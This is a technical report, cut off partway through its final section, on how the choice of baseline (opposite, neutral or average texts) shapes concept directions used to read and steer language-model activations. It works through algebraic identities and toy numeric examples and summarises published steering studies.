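# What to contrast a concept with: opposite, neutral and average baselines for concept directions in language models

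## What a concept direction is and why something is subtracted

A concept direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents one concept, such as love, praise or the fantasy genre, inside a large language model. Researchers build it by running the model on texts that show the concept, averaging the numbers the model computes along the way, and subtracting a second average, the baseline. They then use the vector to detect the concept in new text or to push the model toward it while it writes. Depending on the published method, the baseline comes from texts that show the opposite concept, from neutral texts, or from a broad mixture of texts. The same set of love texts yields a different vector when the baseline changes.

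### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines a version of Google's Gemma model in which each token has an activation of 4,608 numbers at each of 46 layers. You can picture each activation as an arrow in a space with 4,608 axes, called the activation space.

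Most work on concept directions takes activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If the vector for "film" is $h$ after layer 20 and layer 21 computes the update $u$, the vector after layer 21 is $h + u$. The Bau Lab, on a course page, traces the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 also reaches later layers.

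To compare two arrows, researchers use cosine similarity, which ignores length and looks only at direction:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point opposite ways, as *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) explains for a set of emotion directions. For example, the arrow (1, 2) has a cosine of 1 with (2, 4), which is twice as long, and a cosine of 0 with (2, -1).

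### From texts to a direction

A typical method averages activations twice, first over the tokens in each text and then over all the texts for a concept. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations* uses short stories about 171 emotions. It averages each story's activations from the 50th token onward, because the emotion should be clear by then, and then averages over all the stories for each emotion. Other methods use a single token from each text instead of the first average. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for instance, gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept word and takes the activation at the last token.

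This report uses four averages, or means, from here on. The symbols for the first three and the film sentences come from *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about conceptors. A conceptor is a matrix that serves the same purpose as a concept direction but uses several directions at once.

| Symbol | Average activation over | Example, for the concept "praise" |
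|---|---|---|
| $\mu_+$ | texts that show the concept | This film is wonderful |
| $\mu_-$ | texts that show the opposite | This film is awful |
| $\mu_0$ | neutral texts | This film lasts two hours |
| $\mu_{\text{all}}$ | a broad collection of texts | reviews, recipes, news reports |

A difference of means is one of these averages minus another. Subtracting the "awful" average from the "wonderful" average gives $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, the vector from the average criticism to the average praise. When the texts come in matched pairs of equal weight, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that researchers often use "difference of means" loosely for several different contrastive methods.

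Reading a concept means scoring a text by how far its activation $h$ lies along the direction, which is $h \cdot v / \|v\|$. If $v$ captures praise, "I would watch it again tomorrow" should score higher than "I left after ten minutes". A common measure of how well these scores detect the concept is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

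Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of steering, and its sign determines whether the model is pushed toward the concept or away from it. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering package EasySteer, asked a model to comfort a person whose dog had died. Without steering, the model offered condolences. With a happiness direction added, it still said it was sorry, but then described the loss of a pet as "a very special and joyful occasion".

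### Why a raw average is not enough

It would be simpler to use $\mu_+$ alone. The trouble is that activations at a layer do not scatter evenly around zero. They share a large common part, the center, which is there whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as a sum of three parts, which in simplified notation is

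$$h = c + f + e$$

where $c$ is the center, $f$ is the part that belongs to the concept, and $e$ is everything peculiar to the one text. Averaging over many texts makes the peculiarities cancel, and what remains is roughly $c + f$. The center survives, because it is in every text.

In a toy example, the center is (10, 0, 0), fantasy adds (0, 1, 0) and sports adds (0, 0, 1). The two raw averages are then (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, although the two concepts have nothing in common. Subtracting the center from both averages leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

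Real models can behave like this. When Jorgensen and colleagues looked up the words closest to the raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, all three lists had the same top five, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". The center doesn't always dominate this much. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m, into clusters and found that the cluster centers had an average cosine of 0.36 before centering, which is only a moderate resemblance, and about 0 after it.

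A raw average also steers badly. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the average over their concept texts to the activations of two Gemma models. In 58% of the settings they tried, the output was more than twice its normal length, which in their experiments usually meant repetitive or incoherent text. The rate fell to 30% when they first subtracted an average over random sentences from the concept average.

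Averaging cancels the peculiarities of the texts only if they have nothing in common except the concept. If every love text in the collection is a letter, the features of letters survive the averaging and end up in the direction, unless the baseline texts are also letters. Features that enter the direction this way are unintended dimensions. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists the usual ones, which are differences between the two sets of texts in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format or the framing of the task. A baseline therefore has to remove the center, which almost any average over ordinary text will do, and also match the concept texts in everything except the concept.

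### The usual baselines

The antonym baseline $\mu_-$ is the average over texts that show the opposite concept, so the direction runs from one end of the contrast to the other, as in love minus hate. *Dialz* (2025), which documents a Python steering toolkit of the same name, defines a steering vector this way, as the difference between two opposing concepts.

The neutral baseline $\mu_0$ is the average activation over texts that show neither pole, or the activation on an empty prompt. Subtracting it from the love average gives a direction that contrasts love with its absence, without using any hateful text.

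The mean-centered baseline is $\mu_{\text{all}}$, the average over a broad collection of texts not chosen to contrast with the concept. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average over 100 assorted words to get a direction for a word such as "Jupiter".

A mean-centered baseline can also use a narrower collection, as in a sibling average, which includes only related concepts. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations* subtracts the mean over all 171 emotions from each emotion's average, so the direction for pride shows how pride stories differ from emotional stories in general. The method comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

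The recipe also has a second step, which uses neutral texts. After subtracting the emotion average, the researchers find the directions along which activations on neutral transcripts vary most and remove those components from every emotion vector. One recipe can therefore combine two kinds of baseline, but papers that follow it don't always keep both steps. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also cites Sofroniew and colleagues for its method, but its formula removes the neutral components without subtracting the emotion average.

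### The question behind the choice

A person choosing a baseline is usually trying to answer one of three questions, and they are easy to confuse.

- Is the concept present at all? Someone who wants to pick out love letters from a sack of mixed mail, most of it bills and timetables, needs to separate love from its absence.
- Which of two poles does the text lean to? A studio that sorts film reviews already knows that each one contains an opinion, and wants to know whether it is praise or criticism.
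- Which of many related concepts is it? A researcher with a pile of emotional stories may want to tell pride from relief and from gratitude.

A train timetable contains no love, so the question of whether love is present has a clear answer. It makes little sense to ask whether the timetable leans toward love or hate, or which of 171 emotions it expresses. A direction will still give it a score, because the dot product of two vectors is always a number, and the score doesn't show that the question did not apply.

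Steering raises the same questions. Making a dry weather report affectionate adds an emotion that was absent. Turning a hateful reply into a loving one replaces hate with its opposite, and turning a proud speech into a grateful one replaces pride with a related emotion.

In principle, the neutral baseline suits detecting whether a concept is present, the antonym baseline suits determining which of two opposites applies, and the sibling average suits telling related concepts apart. This pairing is a reasonable first guess, but it needs testing. Sometimes the concept limits the options. "Jupiter" and "San Francisco" have no opposites, and the opposite of fantasy as a genre is hard to name.

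Published recipes often don't specify which baseline to use. Xu and colleagues, describing the standard procedure, allow the negative set to contain texts that are "either opposite to or independent of the target concept", so a reader who follows it could build an opposite baseline or something close to a neutral one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 pairs of prompts per behavior, with the behavior expressed in one prompt and suppressed in the other. For a behavior such as flattery, "suppressed" could mean plain politeness or open rudeness.

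Even when a paper names its baseline, the name can be misleading. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) builds a direction for expert style by contrasting an expert answer with one it calls neutral. In its example about quantum computing, the expert answer discusses Josephson effects and charge noise, while the "neutral" answer describes qubits as computer parts that need cold and electricity and can work out difficult problems. The second answer reads like an explanation for a beginner, which is arguably the opposite of expert style. The safest way to find out which baseline a paper used is to read the baseline texts.

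### A clash of names

The words "unipolar" and "bipolar" are easy to misread because one research group has used both for $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, from May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call this vector "unipolar" because adding it favors one pole. For example, a praise-minus-criticism vector strengthens praise and weakens criticism. Their "bipolar" vector is the average over texts from both poles minus an average over random sentences, so it points toward opinion of either kind. *The Geometry Of Conceptors*, from the same group later that year, calls $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ "bipolar" because the texts being compared sit at opposite poles, and uses "unipolar" for $\mu_+ - \mu_0$.

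Each usage makes sense by itself. In May the word described where the vector pushes, and in the later paper it described which texts go into the subtraction. But a reader who assumes the word means the same thing in both papers will get the baseline wrong. The names antonym, neutral and mean-centered baseline avoid this problem because each identifies what is subtracted.

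## How the subtracted baseline changes the direction

If an activation is a sum of parts, as in $h = c + f + e$, then subtracting one average activation from another removes the parts they share and leaves the differences.

### What each subtraction cancels

ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post that came out a few months before the paper on mean-centering, uses sports stories as an example. The average activation over many of them is

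$$x_{\text{sports}} = \text{sports} + \text{stories} + \text{center}$$

where "sports" is what the subject adds and "stories" is what being a story adds. The table shows what remains after each subtraction if this sum is right.

| Subtracted from the sports-story average | What remains |
|---|---|
| nothing | sports + stories + center |
| average over all kinds of text | sports + stories |
| average over stories of many genres | sports |
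| average over fantasy stories | sports − fantasy |

In the second row, the direction still contains the story format, so it would also respond to a story about a shipwreck. In the fourth, the direction no longer contains the format, but it now includes a push away from fantasy. Similarly, according to ojorgensen, love minus hate contains both "more love" and "less hate", provided that the model represents the two as separate parts. If hate were the love vector with its sign reversed, the subtraction would give twice the love vector.

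The center also differs from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, according to the post, activations of different tokens have little in common at first and much more after the first layer. A baseline therefore has to come from the same layer as the concept average. The center may exist because it preserves differences in signal strength, ojorgensen guesses. Before most computations, the model rescales each activation to a standard length, so a weak love signal (0, 0.5) and a strong one (0, 5) would become identical. With a center of (10, 0) added, they become (10, 0.5) and (10, 5), which still differ after rescaling.

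The post describes mean-centering as the most principled way to extract a feature, but acknowledges that this claim is unproven and that its author had not yet run a systematic experiment. The third row of the table is also an approximation, because the average over many genres equals "stories + center" only if the genres' own contributions cancel out, and with a handful of genres they don't.

### Three identities

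The table assumes that activations are sums of parts, but the three results below hold for any activations because they follow from arithmetic on averages.

To compare the antonym baseline with the neutral one, add and subtract the neutral average $\mu_0$:

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = (\mu_+ - \mu_0) - (\mu_- - \mu_0)$$

Love minus hate equals (love minus neutral) minus (hate minus neutral). It lies along the same line as love minus neutral only if hate minus neutral is a multiple of love minus neutral, which requires the neutral baseline $\mu_0$ to lie on the straight line through love and hate. On that line, the two directions agree if neutral lies between love and hate or beyond hate, and are opposite if it lies beyond love.

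A rearrangement shows what the disagreement consists of. Writing $m$ for the midpoint between the poles,

$$\mu_+ - \mu_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) + (m - \mu_0)$$

The neutral-baseline direction is half the antonym vector plus the step from neutral text to the midpoint between love and hate. That step contains what love and hate share but neutral text lacks, such as emotional intensity.

In real models, neutral text does not seem to sit between the poles. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured this for sentiment, political leaning and depression in the middle layer of five models. Their neutral sentences for films included "I watched the film in the evening" and "I had no strong feelings about the film". They drew an axis from the neutral average to the midpoint of the poles and marked its halfway point. If neutral lay on the line between the poles,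 the poles would fall on opposite sides of that mark, but in 119 of 120 fits they fell on the same side. The fits reuse the same sentences, so they are far from independent, but the pattern appears in all five models.

In the same experiment, the researchers moved activations a fixed distance along each direction and scored the result with a linear classifier that separates the two poles. A step along positive minus neutral shifted the score toward the positive pole by 0.055 on average, less than a fifth of the 0.294 shift from an equal step along positive minus negative. In one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, moving along "left-leaning minus neutral" even shifted the political score slightly to the right. The test did not involve generating text, but the results suggest that most of a positive-minus-neutral vector can represent something other than which pole the text favors.

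The second identity concerns the mean-centered baseline. Suppose that a share $p$ of the collection shows the concept and call the average over the remaining texts $\mu_{\text{rest}}$. Then $\mu_{\text{all}} = p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_{\text{rest}}$, and so

$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{rest}})$$

Mean-centering compares the concept with everything else in the collection and then shrinks the resulting vector. If love letters make up 1% of the background corpus for the concept of love, the vector gets 1% shorter but keeps the same direction. The direction does depend on the makeup of the other 99%, for instance whether it consists of news reports or private letters.

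The third identity covers the case where the collection contains only related texts. If it consists of the two poles in equal parts, then $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is their midpoint and

$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

If a dataset has equal numbers of love and hate texts, subtracting its overall mean from the love mean gives exactly half the antonym vector. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues derive this result and the version for unequal shares. With 100 love texts and 300 hate texts, the factor is three quarters. A researcher who mean-centers a dataset with equal amounts of praise and criticism has therefore used an antonym baseline, even if the paper calls it something else, and needs twice the steering coefficient to match the full antonym vector.

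With $k$ related concepts of equal weight, the sibling average gives

$$\mu_1 - \mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{k-1}{k}\left(\mu_1 - \mu_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where $\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the average over the other $k-1$ concepts. For the 171 emotions in the recipe of Sofroniew and colleagues, the factor is 170/171, or about 0.994, so the shrinking is negligible. The pride direction is then, almost exactly, pride minus the average of the other 170 emotions. It inherits any imbalance in the list. If most of the other emotions are unpleasant, part of the pride direction will just be pleasantness.

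The genre row in the table omits that, by the same formula, the direction depends on the other genres in the collection. If the stories are equal parts sports, fantasy and science fiction, subtracting the collection's average from the sports average gives two thirds of the difference between the sports average and the average of the other two genres. The result is close to a pure sports direction only when the collection covers so many genres that no single one matters.

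### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an activation has only three axes: valence (how pleasant the text is), intensity (how emotional it is, pleasantly or not) and text format (how much it looks like an ordinary sentence). The numbers here are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Average activation | Valence | Intensity | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Hate | -3 | 2 | 10 |
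| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Empty prompt | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corpus mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

Subtracting each of the last four rows from the love row gives four candidate love directions.

| Direction | Vector | Length | Cosine with love minus hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love minus hate | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| Love minus neutral | (3, 2, 0) | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| Love minus empty prompt | (3, 2, 6) | 7 | 0.43 |
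| Love minus corpus mean | (2.5, 1.5, 1) | 3.08 | 0.81 |

Love and hate are equally intense, so subtracting hate cancels intensity, but subtracting neutral text does not. The rearranged identity gives the same result, since half the antonym vector is (3, 0, 0), the step from neutral to the midpoint is (0, 2, 0), and they add up to (3, 2, 0). The empty prompt contains no sentence, so subtracting it cancels even less, and text format becomes the largest entry in the resulting "love" direction. Subtracting the corpus mean leaves some of each feature. If love texts made up a tenth of that corpus, the other nine tenths would average about (0.22, 0.33, 8.89). Love minus that average is (2.78, 1.67, 1.11), and nine tenths of this difference is (2.5, 1.5, 1), which equals love minus the corpus mean, as the second identity requires.

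The scores below are the dot products of some texts with each of the four directions. Two of the texts are new, an excited message at (1, 4, 10) and a mildly approving one at (3, 0, 10). The scores are not divided by the length of each direction, so they are comparable only within a column. Dividing them would rescale each column without changing the order of its scores.

| Text | Love − hate | Love − neutral | Love − empty | Love − corpus |
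|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 18 | 13 | 73 | 20.5 |
| Mild approval | 18 | 9 | 69 | 17.5 |
| Excitement | 6 | 11 | 71 | 18.5 |
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Hate | -18 | -5 | 55 | 5.5 |

With the antonym baseline, mild approval and love both score 18. The direction captures only valence, so "the soup was quite nice" could score as high as a declaration of love. With the neutral baseline, love scores 13 and excitement 11, so a goal celebration could be mistaken for affection. Which mistake is worse depends on the texts, and neither will occur with letters that are all either loving or hateful.

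With a neutral baseline, a direction built to detect love can also score hate above neutral text. That doesn't happen with these numbers, where hate scores -5 and the neutral sentence scores 0, because the poles differ from neutral more in valence than in intensity. But if the intensity of both poles rises from 2 to 4, the direction becomes (3, 4, 0) and hate scores 7, while the neutral sentence still scores 0.

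In the empty-prompt column, 60 of love's 73 points come from format. This does no harm when every text is an ordinary sentence, because each gets the same 60 points. But a loving text too short to look much like a sentence, such as a single word at (3, 2, 4), would score 37, below the neutral sentence's 60.

Subtracting a sibling average can produce a direction on which another concept scores higher than the target. Averaging only love and hate gives (0, 2, 10), and love minus that is (3, 0, 0), half the antonym vector. If we add excitement as a third emotion, the love direction becomes (2.67, -0.67, 0). Its intensity entry is now negative because love is calmer than the average of the other two. Mild approval therefore scores 8 on this direction and love only 6.67. This is correct, since the direction describes how love differs from hate and excitement, and being calmer is part of that difference.

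### A feature that is present and a contrast between two values

The difference between love minus neutral and love minus hate has a counterpart in formal work on how language models represent concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) covers concepts that can be flipped by changing a word, such as "king" to "queen" or "man" to "woman". Many concepts have no such word pairs. For example, if the concept is whether a text is about an animal, no word is to "dog" what "queen" is to "king".

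*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of concept. A binary feature is whether an attribute is present, such as being about an animal or not. A binary contrast is between two specific values, such as mammal and bird. Slides by Park and colleagues present the same idea in both forms, as male versus female and as female versus not female. The contrast corresponds to using the opposite as the subtracted baseline, and the feature corresponds to using the concept's absence.

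They define a good vector as one that, when added to the model's activation, makes the concept more likely in the next word without changing the odds of any concept that can vary independently of it or is a subdivision of it. An animal vector should make "dog" and "sparrow" more likely than "table" without favoring either of them. If it also favored mammals over birds, it would mix the animal concept with the mammal-versus-bird concept.

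Under this definition, a contrast has a direction but no fixed length, because doubling the vector still satisfies the conditions. Park and colleagues prove that a feature has both. For a suitable choice of zero point, every word with the attribute has the same dot product with the feature's direction, and every other word has a dot product of 0. "Cat" is therefore exactly as much an animal as "dog". Otherwise, pushing toward animals would also push toward one of the two words. The shared value gives the feature vector a natural length, so feature vectors can be subtracted from one another. The contrast from mammal to bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

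This has the same form as the first identity, with the zero point in place of the neutral average. Anyone who has the bird and mammal vectors can compute the contrast, but the contrast doesn't determine the two vectors, because subtraction removes what they share. In this theory, the bird and mammal vectors are each the animal vector plus a component at right angles to it, so bird minus mammal contains none of the animal vector. By analogy, love minus hate would contain no "emotion", just as subtraction removed intensity in the worked example.

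Choosing a zero point means choosing a baseline. Park and colleagues estimate the zero point by subtracting the average over the model's whole vocabulary, which is a mean-centered baseline. They reason that a random word should score about 0 on a concept it has nothing to do with. This is reasonable given the second identity. Only a small share of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary are about animals, so the average over all tokens is almost the same as the average over those that aren't.

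The researchers tested the theory on a small Gemma model using hundreds of word groups from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each group's vector from 70% of its words. After scaling, the remaining words scored near 1 on that vector, while random words scored near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the words' vectors as a control. Adding the plant-to-animal vector to activations raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only -0.06. Individual reptile-mammal pairs did move, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

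These results apply only in a limited way to ordinary concept directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proofs apply to the model's last layer, just before it picks the next word, whereas people usually take concept directions from middle layers. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the geometry of the inner layers an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) begins to address that question by studying inner layers and names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as a kind of baseball player.

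The right angles are also in dispute. In a space with thousands of axes, almost any two random vectors are close to perpendicular, so finding right angles proves little. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The right angle disappeared when they paired a concept with a randomly chosen parent. When they estimated parent and child from separate samples of words, it remained in the real model but not in the shuffled one. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchy is real but can arise from which words appear near each other, without exactly perpendicular concepts.

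This dispute matters less for choosing a baseline than it might seem. The first identity holds at every layer, so presence and contrast remain distinct even if no directions are orthogonal. Without orthogonality, though, subtraction is not guaranteed to remove the shared part cleanly.

### What the additive picture assumes

Interpreting the result of a subtraction, for example as "sports without the story format", requires assumptions beyond the identities. Jorgensen and colleagues state some of them. Each text may express the concept more or less strongly, but always along the same vector. The peculiarities of individual texts must cancel out, and the average over a sample of the model's training data must be a fair estimate of the center.

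The last assumption is that activations have one center, but Jorgensen and colleagues note evidence that they form distinct clusters. Suppose prose clusters around (10, 0) and computer code around (0, 10). A corpus with equal amounts of both has its mean at (5, 5), where there is no text. Subtracting that mean from the average of some loving prose leaves an offset of (5, -5), which reflects the difference between prose and code, not love. Using the mean of prose as the baseline would remove this offset.

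The picture also assumes that parts don't interact, so that love adds the same vector to a letter as to a song lyric. If the vectors differ, a direction built from letters represents love as it appears in letters. Correcting that requires varied concept texts, because no choice of baseline will do it.

Using an opposite as the baseline raises another difficulty. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalizes the additive picture by treating an activation as a sum of feature vectors, only a few of them active at a time, each with a strength of zero or more. If that is right, and hate has its own feature, a text's hate strength can't fall below zero. Love minus hate then includes a negative hate component, and moving along it past zero hate leads to activations that no natural text produces.

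Some concepts don't lie along a line. Lee and colleagues collect the known cases, including several models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and some that place numbers along a spiral. On an idealized circle of seven evenly spaced days, the average over all days is the center, and Monday minus that average points from the center to Monday. Monday scores 1 along this direction, but Tuesday and Sunday still score about 0.62, so the direction is good for finding days near Monday but poor for picking out Monday itself. An antonym baseline works even less well, because no day is directly opposite Monday, and Thursday and Friday are equally close to it.

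Whether a linear direction exists can also depend on which contrast the researcher picks. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy at a middle layer reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was. A poor result with one pair of opposites can therefore mean that the pair is wrong, in which case changing the baseline won't help.

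The last assumption is that one vector can serve for both reading and steering. In the additive picture, a difference of means estimates the vector that the concept adds to an activation. The best vector for detecting the concept can be different, because a good detector must also be insensitive to the other concepts in the text. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two vectors can be almost perpendicular. They have to be closely aligned only if both have lengths near 1. So a baseline that gives an accurate estimate of the vector that love adds to an activation could still give a mediocre love detector.

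## Subtracting the opposite concept

Building a direction with an antonym baseline takes three steps.

1. Name the opposite. For love, the obvious choice is hate.
2. Write texts in matched pairs that differ only in which pole they show, such as "She loved the house by the river" and "She hated the house by the river".
3. Run the model on all the texts and take the difference of means, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, at one layer.

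The last step cancels anything the two texts in a pair share, which here includes the house, the river, the past tense and the sentence length. The first two steps therefore determine what the direction contains.

When the two sets differ in something besides the concept, the direction can pick up that difference too. In 2016, White built a "smile" direction for an image model by subtracting the average unsmiling face from the average smiling one. The direction also made faces less masculine, because women smiled much more often than men in the photo collection. Removing this effect required the same mix of men and women in both groups.

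### Love minus hate in GPT-2 XL

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used this procedure with a single pair of texts and no averaging. They ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and then on "Hate". "Hate" is two tokens and "Love" is one, so they padded "Love" with a space. Just before layer 6, they subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position, and multiplied the difference by 5. They then added the result to the activations at the first few tokens of a new prompt, "I hate you because".

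Without steering, the model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers chose this example as the best of 30 samples, and most of their other demonstrations as the best of three.

They also claimed, from experience, that a paired subtraction preserves the model's abilities better than adding the love vector alone. As an example, they showed that an unpaired "Love" vector produced text that was not very loving. But this was not an equal comparison, because the unpaired vector had a coefficient of 10 and the paired one had a coefficient of 5. They reported that subtracting the activations for a blank space helped too, even though a space is not the opposite of anything.

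This is because adding ten times the "Love" activation also adds ten times the center, unless something else is subtracted. The examples therefore support subtracting something, but they don't show that an opposite works better than a blank. The paper's tests of preserved ability don't settle this either, because they used a wedding vector built by subtracting a blank. That vector improved predictions on sentences about weddings and left predictions on other sentences intact.

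Using a single pair also makes the result fragile, because nothing averages out the peculiarities of its words. Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20 made completions abusive. The same words in lowercase had little effect, although the resulting vector was not unusually short. The researchers also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model write French. In one attempt, they subtracted "My name is" from "Je m'appelle", and the steered model wrote in English that "the 'appelle' is a mare".

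### Four kinds of opposite

Turner and colleagues give both "hate" and "indifference" as possible opposites of love. These are different baselines, because hate is the other end of a scale, whereas indifference is close to the absence of any feeling. People use at least four kinds of pairs as opposites, and each kind cancels something different.

| Kind | Example pair | What cancels | What remains |
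|---|---|---|---|
| Two ends of a scale | love, hate | the subject, and intensity if both ends are equally strong | position on the scale |
| Either-or | alive, dead | the subject | which of the two states holds |
| Negation | "I talk about weddings", "I do not talk about weddings" | the topic, if the texts line up | the effect of "not" |
| Substitution | "Dragons live in Berkeley", "People live in Berkeley" | the rest of the sentence | dragons as opposed to people |

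Subtracting the opposite concept cancels intensity only if both sets of texts are equally intense. In the worked example from the previous section, the love and hate texts both had an intensity of 2. If the hate texts had an intensity of 4, the direction would be (6, -2, 0), so calmer texts would score higher for love, and the excited message would score -2 instead of 6. A set of hate texts can easily end up more intense than the love texts because furious letters are easy to write.

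An either-or pair has no middle state, so a door that isn't open is closed. For texts about doors, the antonym and neutral baselines should therefore be nearly the same. They differ only when the neutral baseline includes texts to which the question doesn't apply, such as a recipe. Truth and falsehood seem to be an either-or pair, although negated statements complicate this.

Negating a sentence is the easiest way to write its opposite, but the resulting vector is the hardest to interpret. Turner and colleagues built a vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Steering with it made the model bring up weddings, often with the phrase "talk about weddings", even though both sentences are about weddings. One likely reason is that "weddings" is the fourth word of the first sentence and the sixth word of the second, so subtracting position by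 position adds weddings in one place and removes it in another. Averaging over the tokens of each sentence before subtracting would probably cancel much more of the topic.

They made another vector by subtracting "I talk about people getting hurt" from "I never talk about people getting hurt". Given a prompt about a rock flying toward a child, the steered model wrote that "the rock was never talked about" instead of avoiding the injury. In this sample, the vector seems to have added the idea of not talking about something rather than the intended behavior.

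Substitution covers pairs that aren't opposites. Subtracting "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" produced some text that placed the tower in Italy, although slight changes in wording worked much less well. The pair is still useful because the two sentences differ only in the location. But the resulting vector represents Rome as opposed to France, and replacing France with another country would give a different vector.

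### Several opposites, or none

The choice of opposite can matter a lot for a concept like calm. Turner and colleagues contrast calm with anger, and a dataset described below contrasts it with fear. Excitement would also be a reasonable choice. The table gives each emotion invented values on three axes.

| Emotion | Pleasantness | Agitation | Boldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | -2 | 3 | 2 |
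| Fear | -2 | 3 | -2 |
| Excitement | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Subtracting each opposite from calm gives three directions.

- Calm minus anger is (3, -3, -2), which is pleasant, settled and timid.
- Calm minus fear is (3, -3, 2), which is pleasant, settled and bold.
- Calm minus excitement is (-2, -3, -1), which is unpleasant, settled and slightly timid.

Calm minus anger and calm minus fear have a cosine of 0.64. Calm minus excitement has a cosine of 0.28 with calm minus anger and only 0.06 with calm minus fear. Calm minus excitement is a poor detector of calm in mixed text, because a weary, unhappy message at (-2, 0, -1) would score 5 on it and calm would score -2. Each of the three directions correctly represents how calm differs from one particular emotion.

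Only the drop in agitation appears in all three directions. Subtracting the average of the three opposites gives (1.33, -3, -0.33), where agitation is the largest component. Using several opposites is therefore a sensible precaution when no single one is clearly right. As you add more, the baseline becomes an average of sibling concepts.

Word embeddings, older models that assign each word one fixed vector, raise the same problem in a simpler form. Someone who wants an axis for wealth could subtract the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich". But "poor" also means pitiable or of low quality, and "rich" also describes food, so those senses end up in the axis. Averaging in other pairs, such as "affluent" and "impoverished", dilutes these extra senses unless the new pairs share them. For example, if every pair sets a flattering word against an unflattering one, the averaged axis will still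 reflect how flattering a word is.

Many concepts, such as nurses or the fantasy genre, have no opposite, so a researcher can only subtract an arbitrarily chosen concept from the same category. If a researcher looking for a nurse direction subtracted texts about doctors, the content about hospitals, patients and medicine would mostly cancel. The direction would then capture whatever separates the two professions, which might include gender stereotypes. Subtracting texts about carpenters would keep the medical content, so the direction would probably respond to doctors too.

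### Feature Stories and its 1,036 pairs

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the antonym baseline on the largest scale of the studies discussed here. Its dataset, Feature Stories, contains 1,036 pairs of a concept and its "antagonist", chosen for their relevance to AI safety. The pairs include honesty and deception, warmth and coldness, and uncertainty notes and certainty claims.

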